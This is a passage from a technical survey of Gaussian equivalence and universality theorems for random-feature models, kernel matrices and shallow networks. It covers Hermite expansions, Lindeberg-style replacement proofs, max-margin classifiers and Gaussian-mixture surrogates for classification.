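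E[ ( g(s) − h(πs + √(ρ − π²) t) )² ],

where t is a standard normal variable independent of s, and π and ρ are two numbers that depend on the fit. The function h is an optional last step, such as taking the sign. On a new input, the output before that step is thus a multiple of s plus noise that has nothing to do with the target.

The target has the expansion g(s) = Σₖ gₖ Heₖ(s). Without the last step h, the test error can't fall below g₂² + g₃² + …, however large the fixed ratio n/d is. The target sign(s) has variance 1, and its linear part accounts for g₁² = 2/π ≈ 0.637, so the error stays above 0.363. The target |s| has variance 0.363 and no linear part, so the model never does better than predicting the mean. If h takes the sign at the end, a model that has learned only s can classify sign(s) perfectly.

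Even the linear part cannot be fully recovered from finitely many neurons, because each neuron adds noise. With ReLU and three neurons per input dimension, the best linear model on the features explains about 86% of the variance of s, even with unlimited data. The error formulas apply directly because the feature covariance, apart from the constant, is close to μ₁²WWᵀ + μ*²I. For d = 200 and p = 600, this covariance has about 200 eigenvalues between roughly 0.2 and 2 and 400 near 0.09.

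This result does not imply that kernel methods learn only linear functions of real images. The argument assumes that wⱼ·x and wₗ·x are nearly uncorrelated for most pairs of neurons. If the inputs have unequal variances, the typical correlation is about one over the square root of the effective dimension. CIFAR-5m has an effective dimension of about 9, so the typical correlation is about one third. Its square and cube, 0.11 and 0.04, are far too large to neglect when there are hundreds of neurons. The linear-plus-noise formula therefore describes random features of photographs poorly. The Gaussian predictions that matched experiments on images used the measured covariance of the features, which still includes the nonlinear parts.

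### From kernel matrices to fitted weights

The first result of this kind concerned kernel matrices. For inputs of fixed dimension, Vladimir Koltchinskii and Evarist Giné had shown that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix approach those of the kernel as n grows. El Karoui let n and d grow in proportion in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010) and found different behaviour. Consider a kernel of the form K(x, x′) = f(x·x′/d). For two different examples, x·x′/d is about 1/√d, so one can replace f by its first-order Taylor expansion around zero, as *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) summarizes the result. For an example paired with itself, x·x/d is close to 1. The kernel matrix is then approximately

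f(0) + f′(0) xᵢ·xⱼ/d, plus f(1) − f(0) − f′(0) on the diagonal.

For the kernel exp(x·x′/d), the extra diagonal term is e − 2, or about 0.72, so ridge regression with this kernel is nearly the same as linear regression with an intercept and a ridge larger by 0.72. El Karoui concluded that in high dimensions, nonlinear kernel methods may behave like their linear counterparts. Random features show the same effect. The kernel of infinitely many ReLU neurons has f(0) = μ₀² = 0.159, f′(0) = μ₁² = 0.25 and a diagonal remainder of μ*² = 0.091, so the noise in the features acts as a built-in ridge.

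The Taylor step assumes that different training examples are nearly perpendicular. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire et al., 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise and therefore train on several noisy copies of each image. Copies of the same image are far from perpendicular, so the linear equivalent needs a further term that links them. This term produces a separate group of small eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors encode the noise added to individual training images, and the model learns them last.

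In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), Pennington and Worah studied a finite number of random neurons rather than kernels. They found that the limiting eigenvalue distribution of the feature covariance follows from a quartic equation that depends on the activation only through a few Gaussian averages. Two years later, Sandrine Péché recognized that a linear term plus independent noise gives the same distribution. In *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), Song Mei and Andrea Montanari derived the full test error of ridge regression on random features and related it to a Gaussian model with matching low-order statistics.

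Eigenvalues alone are not enough for other losses or for networks whose first layer learns. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019) approached these problems through the distribution of a neuron's weighted input. They also reinterpreted the model by treating the nonlinear features as the learner's inputs. Images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the hidden manifold model describes an image's content with a short Gaussian vector c, which the learner never sees. The learner receives the input x = f(Fc), where F is a matrix and f acts on each coordinate, and the label depends only on c. By the same replacement as before, x acts like a linear function of c plus noise.

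Goldt and colleagues derived that any fixed number of weighted sums of the inputs, together with the sums of c that determine the label, are jointly Gaussian in the limit. F doesn't have to be random, but the learner's weights must not align too closely with it. The result covers a two-layer network with both layers trained by gradient descent, using each example only once. The weights before each step are therefore independent of the next example, so the Gaussian description applies throughout training. For 10,000 inputs generated from 100 hidden variables, the predicted error closely matched the error in a single training run.

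*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* proved this and gave an explicit bound on the distance from a Gaussian. The bound allows a small group of neurons to have strongly correlated weights, which matters for generators trained on data. It is stricter for activations with a quadratic term, such as ReLU. For these activations and random F, the bound vanishes at the usual rate only if the weights are nearly perpendicular to the vector of all ones, because equal weights add up the quadratic component that all neurons share. The paper also conjectured that the equivalence extends to deep generators and to weights fitted on a fixed training set. In its experiments, predictions matched simulations with image generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the labels came from a random network applied to the hidden variables.

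Weights fitted on a fixed training set are harder to treat because they depend on every example in it. A central limit theorem for fixed weights doesn't apply to them directly, and the nonlinear model and its Gaussian equivalent have different fitted weights. Hu and Lu handled this by replacing the nonlinear training examples with their Gaussian equivalents one at a time, and by showing that, with high probability, no single fitted weight is large. If one weight dominated, the model's output would behave like that of a single neuron, which is not Gaussian. Their proof requires an odd activation, which excludes ReLU, so for ReLU they rely on simulations.

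Dominik Schröder, Hugo Cui and colleagues extended the equivalence in 2023 to networks with several random layers, applying the replacement to each layer in turn. For ridge regression, they proved it when the target is a network that shares those layers, and they conjectured it for other convex losses and other targets. The linear part makes up 73% of the variance of a ReLU neuron (0.25 out of 0.341). After two layers, 54% of the variance is still linear in the input if the outputs of each layer are centred and rescaled before the next. In this regime, adding random layers therefore adds noise but does not expand the set of functions the model can learn.

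### The quadratic regime

In the quadratic regime, n and p grow in proportion to d². For d = 200, 40,000 neurons can span the 20,100-dimensional space of quadratic functions. The sum 3p/d² no longer vanishes, so the quadratic parts of different neurons overlap and the model can learn quadratic targets. Terms of degree three and higher still act as noise. The natural Gaussian equivalent keeps the linear and quadratic terms and replaces each quadratic Hermite polynomial of the inputs with an independent Gaussian variable.

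Wen and colleagues found that this surrogate can give wrong errors. Their explanation is easiest to follow if the features are simply all the quadratic Hermite polynomials of x. A linear model on these features computes

(xᵀBx − Tr B)/√2

for some symmetric matrix B. Along the eigenvectors of B, this is a sum of independent terms bᵢ(Gᵢ² − 1)/√2, where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue dominates, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian. If B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the output is a shifted square of one Gaussian variable, which is strongly skewed.

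Which case occurs depends on the target. The target He₂(u·x) corresponds to B = uuᵀ, with one nonzero eigenvalue. Ridge regression recovers a multiple of this matrix plus an error spread over many directions, so the output on a new input is approximately

α He₂(s) + a Gaussian variable, where s = u·x.

A quadratic target with random coefficients has no dominant eigenvalue, so both the labels and the fitted output are nearly Gaussian. The two targets have the same Gaussian surrogate, but it correctly describes only the random one.

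The difference has no effect if the training and test losses are both squared errors, because only means and covariances enter, but it matters as soon as either loss is something else. For example, suppose we fit the model to the labels He₂(s) by ridge regression and classify inputs by the sign of the output, and α equals the standard deviation of the Gaussian part. The correlation between output and label is then 0.71. For a jointly Gaussian pair with this correlation, the signs disagree 25% of the time. For the true distribution, they disagree about 29% of the time, because He₂(s) is often close to zero but is never below −0.71.

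Wen and colleagues show the same pattern in simulations with ReLU features, d = 50 and n = 1,250. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss (used by support vector machines) and tested with either squared error or misclassification rate. With random coefficients, the Gaussian prediction was right for all four combinations. For a target that depends on one projection, it was right only when both training and testing used squared error.

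Their repair is the conditional Gaussian equivalent. It keeps the true distribution of the projections on which the label depends, along with their quadratic Hermite polynomials, and makes everything else Gaussian. With one projection s, the feature of neuron j becomes

μ₀ + μ₁ (wⱼ·u) s + μ₂ (wⱼ·u)² He₂(s) + a Gaussian remainder independent of s.

The coefficient (wⱼ·u)² is about 1/d, so each neuron is still almost Gaussian. But the squares of these coefficients sum to about 3p/d² over all the neurons, so a linear model can combine the neurons into a visible non-Gaussian signal. This sum vanishes in the proportional regime, so the plain equivalence holds there. A label that depends on m projections needs m(m + 1)/2 extra non-Gaussian features. Since m stays fixed as d grows, the model remains almost entirely Gaussian and one can still compute its errors.

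One also has to decide which variable to treat as Gaussian. The label sign(He₂(s)), for example, is a function of both s and He₂(s). Treating s as Gaussian gives the right answer, but treating He₂(s) as Gaussian gives the wrong surrogate, even in the proportional regime. Wen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by writing every label in terms of polynomials of fixed degree that are approximately Gaussian. They identify these polynomials using a theorem of David Nualart and Giovanni Peccati, by which a standardized combination of Hermite polynomials of the same degree is asymptotically Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment tends to 3, the value for a Gaussian.

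The proof that the conditional equivalent gives the correct errors covers polynomial activations and smooth convex losses, and requires the linear coefficient μ₁ to shrink slowly as d grows. Simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. For logistic labels with d = 50, the conditional equivalent predicted how many neurons a model needs to classify every training example correctly, while the plain Gaussian equivalent got this number wrong.

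Theorists who study the squared error still often assume universality outside the proportional regime, with some justification. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) consider a teacher with m = d^α ReLU neurons and a much wider student that trains only on the teacher's predictions. A threshold ν determines the teacher's error and solves Σⱼ ψⱼ/(ψⱼ + ν) = m, where the ψⱼ are the kernel eigenvalues. This is the ridgeless equation for κ, with the number of neurons in place of the number of examples. If the student stops training early enough, its error can scale as the square of the teacher's. For ReLU, they derive this by explicitly assuming Gaussian universality, which they support with simulations but don't prove.

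### Features after one gradient step

A single training step of the first layer is also enough to break the plain equivalence, even in the proportional regime. Let θⱼ be the second-layer weight of neuron j. If the network's initial output is small, the gradient of the squared loss moves wⱼ in the direction

θⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

If we replace the factor σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) with its mean μ₁, the gradient step adds approximately cθⱼv to wⱼ, where v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the same for every neuron and c depends on the step size. If the label is g(u·x), the average of v is g₁u, a multiple of the target direction u. For the target sign(u·x) and n = 4d, the correlation between v·x and u·x is about 0.85.

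Jimmy Ba, Murat Erdogdu and colleagues analysed this step in 2022 and found that its effect depends on its size. If the step changes each neuron's weights only by order 1/√p, the plain equivalence still holds, and the features still can't outperform the best linear function of the input. If the change is comparable to the initial length of the weights, the neurons all share the direction v, so their weight vectors are no longer nearly perpendicular and the higher-degree terms no longer act as independent noise for each neuron.

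With s = v·x held fixed, averaging a ReLU neuron over the rest of the input gives a nonlinear function of t = cθⱼs, which equals 0.08, 0.40 and 1.08 at t = −1, 0 and 1. Two neurons with opposite values of θⱼ add up to 1.17 at t = ±1 but 0.80 at t = 0, so the second layer can combine neurons into nonlinear functions of s. The model gains this ability only along v. If the target has no linear part, as with He₂(u·x), then v has no component along u, and after one step with n proportional to d the network has learned nothing about the target.

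Yatin Dandi, Florent Krzakala and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the number of examples is proportional to d, one large step can learn only a single direction. Learning several at once requires a number proportional to d². They, too, conditioned on the learned directions and treated the rest of the features as Gaussian to make the analysis tractable. In 2024, Hugo Cui, Luca Pesce and colleagues used this description to derive the exact test error in the proportional regime. Their formula closely matched the learning curves of real networks after one step.

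In this case, a Gaussian surrogate with the correct total covariance may fail even for ridge regression. The slope of a ReLU neuron, averaged over the rest of the input, depends on s, so the variance of the Gaussian part differs between examples. The qᵢ then also depend on s, so they can't all be close to a common value, much as with vectors of unequal length. However, the ridge predictions of Loureiro and colleagues stayed accurate for a trained network's features on Fashion-MNIST, so the effect must have been small there.

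### Complex-valued features

Networks that process radio signals or medical scans often use complex numbers. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, extends the replacement to them. Let h be the complex input of a neuron and h̄ its conjugate. The equivalent feature is

μ + c₁h + c₂h̄ + noise.

The term in h̄ is new. It appears because most complex activations act differently on the real and imaginary parts, so their best linear approximation involves both h and h̄. The surrogate's noise must also match both a variance and a pseudo-variance. For a complex variable z with mean zero, the variance E|z|² gives its overall size, and the pseudo-variance E[z²] describes how its values spread over different directions in the complex plane.

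Suppose the real and imaginary parts of h are independent with equal variance, and the activation is max(0, Re h). Its linear part is ½ Re h = ¼(h + h̄), so c₁ = c₂ = ¼. The remainder is real, so its pseudo-variance equals its variance. Noise with the same variance but zero pseudo-variance would be a poor replacement because it would vary equally along the real and imaginary axes. If the activation instead applies ReLU separately to the real and imaginary parts of h, the conjugate term and the pseudo-variance both vanish, and the ordinary form of the replacement is enough.

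Kanazawa proves that, for inputs h with zero pseudo-variance, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance have the same limit as those of the surrogate. It is still a conjecture that the training and test errors also agree.

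## Other losses: replacing the data by Gaussians one sample at a time

The proofs for ridge regression start from an explicit formula for the fitted weights. Logistic regression has no such formula, and neither does the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) or the absolute error |y − w·x|. We only know that the fitted weights minimize

Σᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ; yᵢ) + ρ(w),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and ρ is a penalty on the weights. To compare real features with their Gaussian surrogate, mathematicians turn one dataset into the other in small steps and bound the change in this minimum along the way.

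### Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem

Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg used this method in 1922 to prove the central limit theorem. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent variables with mean zero and variance one, and let S be their sum divided by √n. If every xᵢ were standard normal, S would be standard normal too. So it's enough to replace the xᵢ with normal variables gᵢ, one at a time, and show that the average of h(S) hardly changes for any smooth function h.

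Consider one replacement, and let A be the rest of the sum. Then

h(A + x/√n) = h(A) + h′(A) x/√n + h″(A) x²/(2n) + remainder,

and the remainder is at most M|x|³/(6n^(3/2)), where M bounds the third derivative of h. Since A is independent of x, the averages of the first three terms depend only on the mean and variance of x. They are therefore the same for xᵢ and gᵢ, and only the remainders differ. The average of |x|³ is 1 for a coin flip of ±1 and about 1.60 for a normal variable, so for coin flips each replacement changes the average of h(S) by at most 0.43M/n^(3/2). All n replacements together change it by at most 0.43M/√n, which goes to zero.

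The same argument works for a weighted sum w·x of coin flips, where w has length one. The bound becomes 0.43M Σⱼ|wⱼ|³, which is at most 0.43M times the largest |wⱼ|. A weighted sum is therefore close to Gaussian if no weight is large.

In 2006, Sourav Chatterjee extended the method from sums to other smooth functions of many variables in *A generalization of the Lindeberg principle*. The extension works as long as each variable has only a small influence on the function. Satish Korada and Andrea Montanari applied it to learning problems in *Applications of Lindeberg Principle in Communications and Statistical Learning* (2010). Their results cover independent features, so one can replace the entries of the data matrix individually.

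A minimized loss isn't a smooth function of the data, because a small change in the data can make the best w jump. The usual remedy is a soft minimum. If L(w) is the penalized training loss per example, one replaces its minimum with

−(1/(nβ)) log Σ_w exp(−nβ L(w)),

where the sum runs over a fine grid of N weight vectors. This is smooth if L is, and it lies below the smallest L(w) on the grid by at most log(N)/(nβ). N grows exponentially with p, so log(N)/n stays bounded in the proportional regime, and a large β makes the error as small as desired.

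### Replacing a whole sample

Features computed from the same image depend on each other, so they can't be replaced individually. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu replace one example's entire feature vector at a time.

Let w₋ be the weights fitted to all the other examples, some of them real and some already Gaussian. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of their total penalized loss at w₋. Adding an example (x, y) raises the minimum by approximately

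min over v of [ ℓ(v; y) + (v − s)²/(2γ) ], where s = w₋·x and γ = xᵀH⁻¹x.

A model fitted without the new example predicts s for it. Refitting with it moves this prediction to v, which reduces the loss on the new example but increases the loss on the others by about (v − s)²/(2γ). If ℓ is half the squared error and the penalty is (δ/2)‖w‖², γ is exactly the number qᵢ from the analysis of ridge regression.

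Since w₋ and H don't depend on x, two properties of x determine whether a Gaussian vector would raise the minimum by the same amount on average. The first is γ, which must be close to a common value. This is the same condition on quadratic forms as for ridge regression. The second is the distribution of s. For half the squared error, the increase is (y − s)²/(2(1 + γ)), and its average depends only on means and covariances, so ridge regression doesn't need Gaussian outputs. For any other loss, the average generally depends on the whole distribution of s.

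For example, let γ = 1, and suppose s differs from the label either by exactly ±1 or by a standard normal amount. With half the squared error as the loss, adding the example raises the minimum by 0.25 on average in both cases. With the absolute error, it raises the minimum by 0.50 on average in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Each of the n examples contributes such a difference, so the discrepancy in the training loss per example doesn't shrink as n grows.

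If s is nearly Gaussian, the differences are small enough that their sum is also small. Hu and Lu follow the average of h(minimum/p) for a smooth function h and expand it to second order around the problem without the example being replaced. In their setting, the distribution of s differs from a Gaussian by an amount of order 1/√p, so the first-order term changes by about 1/p^(3/2) per replacement. The second-order term is of order 1/p². Since n is proportional to p, the n replacements together change the average by about 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors.

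This proof needs each example to have little effect on the fitted weights. The theorem therefore requires a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty meets these conditions, but the hinge loss and the absolute error don't because they have kinks.

### A continuous path

Saeed and Montanari change all the examples at once, but gradually. For features with mean zero, they pair each real vector x with an independent Gaussian vector g of the same covariance and form

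u(t) = sin(t) x + cos(t) g.

As t goes from 0 to π/2, u(t) changes from the Gaussian vector to the real one. Its covariance stays the same because sin²(t) + cos²(t) = 1.

The rate of change of u(t) is cos(t) x − sin(t) g, which is uncorrelated with u(t). If x were Gaussian, the two would be independent, and the average rate of change of the soft minimum would be zero. For real features, this average tends to zero if their projections are nearly Gaussian. This is hard to prove because the soft minimum's rate of change has a weighted average over all the weight vectors on the grid in its denominator, so it depends on a number of projections that grows without bound. Saeed and Montanari approximate the reciprocal of this weighted average by a polynomial of fixed degree, so that only a fixed number of projections matter at a time. A fixed number of projections are jointly nearly Gaussian whenever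 each one is nearly Gaussian for all permitted weights.

This argument bounds the change in the minimum without tracking the fitted weights, so it doesn't need convexity. In one simulation, Saeed and Montanari fitted tanh(w·x) to the labels by squared error, a non-convex problem. With only 200 examples, the training and test errors on random features closely matched those on the Gaussian surrogate. The match was equally good for neural tangent features, the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its first-layer weights.

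### Which projections are nearly Gaussian

The central premise of the theorem is that w·x must be nearly Gaussian for every weight vector w that the fit could choose. More precisely, there has to be a set 𝒮 of weight vectors such that

max over w in 𝒮 of |E h(w·x) − E h(w·g)| → 0

for every bounded function h with bounded slope. Both the weights considered in the fit and the weights that determine the labels must lie in 𝒮. The projections must also have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, up to a constant.

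Features that are independent coin flips of ±1 illustrate the condition. If w has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features, w·x is nearly Gaussian, and the average of |w·x| is 0.796, compared with 0.798 for a standard normal variable. If w instead has a weight of 1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest, w·x is always ±1, so the average of |w·x| is 1.

Saeed and Montanari construct a loss that is minimized at such a vector. It equals |1 − |t|| for an output t between −2 and 2, and 1 outside that range. On coin flips, any w with a single nonzero weight of 1 has zero training loss. On Gaussian data, every fixed w of length one has an average loss of about 0.52, and with enough examples per feature, even the lowest training loss is above some positive constant. Universality fails even though the features are independent and have ideal covariance, because the minimum lies at a weight vector whose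 projection isn't Gaussian.

For independent features, this kind of failure can only push the training error below the Gaussian value. The fit can always use spread-out weight vectors, which give the same loss as in the Gaussian problem, and it will choose a concentrated one only if the loss is lower still. (This assumes that the Gaussian problem has a spread-out solution.)

The condition allows many weights to be zero, as long as the prediction doesn't depend too much on a few features. The lasso, for example, uses the penalty λΣⱼ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. If 5,000 of 50,000 weights remain and have similar sizes, each is about 0.014 when the weight vector has length one, and the projection w·x is nearly Gaussian. If only three equal weights remain, each is 0.58, and w·x can take just four values when the features are coin flips.

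Small weights are enough to make w·x approximately Gaussian when the features are independent, but not in general. With neural tangent features, each neuron contributes d features, which are the d inputs multiplied by a common factor that depends on the neuron's response. If w gives a weight of 1/√d to each of one neuron's features and zero to all others, every weight goes to zero as d grows, but w·x remains a normal variable multiplied by a random factor, which isn't Gaussian. For these features, Saeed and Montanari therefore arrange the weights in a matrix with one column per neuron and bound its largest singular value. The same problem occurs on MNIST, where the non-Gaussian first principal component involves hundreds of pixels.

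In some cases, the fitted weights provably satisfy the condition without it being imposed. If p exceeds n by a fixed fraction, many weight vectors give the same outputs on the training set. For random features, and for features that are independent after a suitable linear transformation, Saeed and Montanari show that if one of the minimizers has bounded length, there is also one whose largest weight tends to zero. They also verify the conditions for convex losses with a ridge penalty when the features are independent.

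The fitted model's outputs on the training examples are usually not Gaussian, even for Gaussian data, because the fitted weights depend on those examples. With the absolute error, for instance, refitting makes the prediction equal the label whenever |s − y| is less than γ. If s − y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation γ, the model fits 68% of the training labels exactly.

### From training error to test error

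Two datasets can have the same minimum training loss but different fitted weights. Suppose only two weight vectors, A and B, come close to the minimum. On Gaussian data, A has a training loss of 0.300 and B has 0.301. On real data, these values are swapped. The minimum is 0.300 on both datasets, and each vector's loss changes by only 0.001, but training gives A on Gaussian data and B on real data. If A has a test error of 0.4 and B has 0.6, the test errors of the two fits differ by 0.2.

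To connect the two errors, Saeed and Montanari add a small multiple of the test error to the training loss. Let T(w) be the test error of w on Gaussian data and define

m(s) = min over w of [ L(w) + s·T(w) ],

where s is now a small number of either sign. No one could run this procedure in practice, because it uses the unknown test error, but it works as a device in the proof. Since T(w) depends only on w, it counts as part of the penalty, and the theorem for the training error applies to m(s) for every s. Evaluating the bracket at the weights ŵ fitted with s = 0 gives, for s > 0,

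(m(s) − m(0))/s ≤ T(ŵ) ≤ (m(0) − m(−s))/s.

The outer expressions have the same limits on real and Gaussian data. When the limit of m(s) has a well-defined slope at zero, these expressions approach each other as s goes to zero. They then determine T(ŵ), so the test errors must agree. In the example with A and B, the difference between the two training losses disappears in the limit, and m(s) has slope 0.4 to the right of zero and 0.6 to the left. The inequality then only bounds the test error between 0.4 and 0.6.

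Saeed and Montanari give two alternatives to this slope condition. One requires a convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and convergence of both errors in the Gaussian problem. The other requires any weight vector whose test error differs noticeably from the limit to have a noticeably higher training loss. The convergence, the gap in training loss and the slope are all properties of the Gaussian problem, where researchers have better tools for checking them. The last step replaces T(ŵ) with the test error on real data, which again requires ŵ·x to be nearly Gaussian for a new example.

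If the model can fit the training set exactly in many ways, these conditions may all fail. For this case, Saeed and Montanari prove the weaker result that, under a continuity condition, the lowest test error among all weight vectors with nearly zero training loss is the same for real and Gaussian data. They note that the same argument works for the highest test error. The result doesn't determine where between these extremes the test error of a particular algorithm's solution lies.

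Hu and Lu similarly add two terms, one proportional to the variance of the output and the other to its covariance with the projection that determines the label. The slopes of the minimum with respect to the coefficients of these terms give the limits of the variance and covariance, which determine the joint Gaussian distribution of the output and projection. This distribution gives both the share of misclassified examples and the squared error.

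### Max-margin classifiers and augmented data

When a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, the max-margin classifier is the w of length one that makes the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ as large as possible. As Saeed and Montanari point out, finding it isn't directly a problem of minimizing an average loss. The two are related, because a margin c is achievable exactly when some w of length one makes the average of max(0, c − yᵢ w·xᵢ) zero. But universality shows only that the minimum average tends to zero on both datasets. It would do so even if √n examples fell short of the margin, and a single such example rules out c.

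In 2023, Saeed, Montanari, Feng Ruan and Youngtak Sohn solved this problem for random features and for independent features. They showed that the number of support vectors, the examples that lie at the margin and determine the classifier, is proportional to n, so a few unusual examples can't control the result. It follows that the number of features needed to separate the classes is asymptotically the same as for Gaussian features, and so is the max-margin classifier's misclassification rate.

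The arguments so far assume independent examples. Data augmentation breaks this assumption by adding mirrored, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image to the training set. If we replaced only one copy with a Gaussian vector, w₋ would not be independent of that copy, because the other copies of the image carry information about it. In 2025, Matthew Mallory, Kevin Han Huang and Morgane Austern proved universality for logistic regression on data with this kind of block dependence. The Gaussian surrogate must reproduce the covariances between copies of the same image as well as the covariance within each copy. Yaakoubi and colleagues note that this result also relies on nearly Gaussian projections.

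### What replaces the Gaussian formula

Yaakoubi and colleagues consider this a serious restriction, because the fitted weights often align with the very structure that makes the data non-Gaussian. They derive a formula for the output on a new example x without assuming that it is Gaussian:

ŵ·x ≈ m·x + αz,

where m is the average of the fitted weights over training sets and z is a standard normal variable independent of x and its label. The variance α² equals Tr(CΣ), where C is the covariance of the fitted weights from one training set to the next. These fluctuations are spread over many directions, so their contribution to the output is Gaussian. The average weights can point in a specific direction, so m·x keeps whatever distribution the data have along it. In the limit, the output is Gaussian exactly when m·x is.

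Two further numbers, γ and ν, are needed to find m and α. As before, γ measures how easily the model can change its prediction on one example, and ν is an effective curvature of the loss. For an output u = m·x + αz, let v be the value that minimizes ℓ(v; y) + (v − u)²/(2γ), and let ξ = u − v. If the features have mean zero and the training objective is the average loss plus ρ(w), the equations are

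γ = Tr(ΣQ)/n, with Q = (νΣ + D)⁻¹,

ν = E[zξ]/(αγ),

α² = Tr(ΣQΣQ) · E[ξ²]/(nγ²),

∇ρ(m) = −E[xξ]/γ,

where D is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalty at w = 0. The averages run over real examples (x, y) and over z.

For half the squared error, ξ = γ(u − y)/(1 + γ). The averages then involve only products of pairs of features and labels, ν equals 1/(1 + γ), and the equations reduce to those for ridge regression. For a linear target with independent noise, Yaakoubi and colleagues conclude that the squared test error depends on the features only through their mean and covariance, even if the output isn't Gaussian. For other losses, ξ isn't linear in u, so the distribution of m·x affects m and α themselves.

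The formula also gives the share of misclassified examples. Suppose a model is trained with squared error on p independent ±1 features, with n = 0.8p samples and no noise or ridge, and the label y is the first feature. The Gaussian theory predicts a squared test error of 0.20. The model recovers 80% of the target's coefficient, so the missing part contributes 0.04 and the fluctuations contribute α² = 0.16. The output is therefore about 0.8y + 0.4z, where z is a standard normal variable. It has the wrong sign only if z is more than two standard deviations from zero in the direction opposite to y, which happens 2.3% of the time. In the Gaussian surrogate, the squared error is still 0.20, but the first feature is normal and often close to zero, so the signs of the output and label disagree 14.8% of the time.

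The penalty matters less than the loss. Yaakoubi and colleagues find that a smooth, strongly convex penalty that doesn't couple different weights too strongly can be replaced by a quadratic one without changing the limiting mean and variance of the output. Each weight fluctuates by only about 1/√n between training sets, so the cubic terms of the penalty are of order n^(−3/2) per weight, and their sum over all weights goes to zero. This argument doesn't cover the lasso, whose penalty has a kink at zero, but other proofs establish universality for the lasso with squared loss when the features are independent.

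The formula also shows which part of the data can cause a breakdown. Suppose x is the sum of a structured part and independent Gaussian noise with covariance C_N, where the structured part lies in a subspace F and carries all the information about the label. With a ridge-type quadratic penalty, m lies in (D + νC_N)⁻¹F. Only the structured part can then make the output non-Gaussian. A mixture of two Gaussian clusters is a simple example.

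Yaakoubi and colleagues tested the formula on raw MNIST pixels, with threes and sixes in one class and fours and sevens in the other. The histogram of the outputs closely matched the new formula and clearly differed from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The corrected predictions followed the measured performance, but predictions that assumed Gaussian outputs missed it. Training a model on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance also failed to reproduce it.

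The theory behind these predictions isn't fully proved. The equations for m and α rest on a conjecture that extends the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. For Gaussian data, this theorem replaces a minimization problem with a random matrix by a simpler one with only two random vectors. The formula for the output also assumes that the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian across training sets. Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample to this assumption in the proportional regime. For losses other than the squared error, the corrected formula also needs more information than the Gaussian one, because its averages depend on the joint distribution of the label and m·x on real data, not just on the covariance of the features and their correlation with the labels.

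## Classification: clusters, labels and training error

Pictures of coats resemble one another more than they resemble pictures of sandals, so the feature vectors of a labelled dataset form clusters. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't reproduce them. The natural next surrogate is a Gaussian mixture, with a separate Gaussian for each class. Whether the clusters affect a linear model's error depends mostly on how the labels relate to them.

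### Coin-flip labels

The training losses that Gerace and colleagues measured on real images with coin-flip labels matched the Gaussian prediction. For least squares without a ridge penalty, this agreement follows from linear algebra. With n = 400 samples, p = 100 features, and labels that are independent of the features and have mean zero and variance 1, the fitted values are the projection of the labels onto the 100-dimensional space spanned by the columns of the data matrix. The errors are the projection onto the remaining 300 dimensions. Since the labels have the same variance in every direction, the errors have on average 300/400 of the labels' squared length, so the mean training error is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75.

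This holds for any data of full rank, including images and the sparse vectors for which the Gaussian prediction of test error is wrong. For labels of ±1, the result for a single training set is typically within about 0.03 of 0.75. Gerace and colleagues, whose loss includes a factor of ½, prove the corresponding limit for arbitrary Gaussian mixtures, but the match on real images does not depend on what the images look like.

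With a ridge, the average training error becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (δ/(δ + sᵢ))²,

where the sᵢ are the n eigenvalues of XXᵀ. This does depend on the data, but only through the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, and these follow the Gaussian prediction whenever quadratic forms concentrate.

Part of the hinge loss curve follows from a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965. He counted the labellings of n points with p features that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. If every set of p points is linearly independent, the count depends only on n and p. With 100 features, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of all labellings of 200 points, but fewer than one in 1,000 labellings of 250 points. So without a ridge, the hinge loss rises from zero near n = 2p for practically any data. The theorem doesn't determine the loss beyond that point, because multiplying each example by its own positive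 number changes the loss without affecting whether the classes are separable.

The theorems of Gerace and colleagues help explain this part of the curve. They consider a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian clusters and a convex loss that stays the same when the output and the label both change sign, as the hinge, logistic and squared losses do. They prove that the cluster means have no effect on the limiting training loss. Roughly, turning w towards a cluster's mean shifts all the outputs in that cluster the same way, which doesn't help because half of its labels are +1 and half are −1. If all clusters also have the same covariance, the mixture has the same training loss as a single Gaussian with that covariance, at every ridge. Without a ridge, that covariance has no effect either, provided the minimizer is unique, because the labels don't depend on x and one can therefore write x = Σ^(1/2)z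 and absorb Σ^(1/2) into w.

Gerace and colleagues tested the hinge and squared losses at several ridge penalties, and the curves for real images matched the Gaussian predictions in every case. The hinge results for n above 2p are therefore evidence about images, unlike the least-squares results.

The assumption of equal covariances matters in principle. Gerace and colleagues built two clusters in 900 dimensions, both centred at zero but with very different covariances, and the training loss differed from that of a single Gaussian. The differences were small and shrank for large ridges. For the squared loss, they necessarily vanished as the ridge went to zero. Real classes surely have unequal covariances, but Gerace and colleagues suggest that their effect is too small to see, and that the covariances of different classes look similar once the images have passed through random features or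 a wavelet transform.

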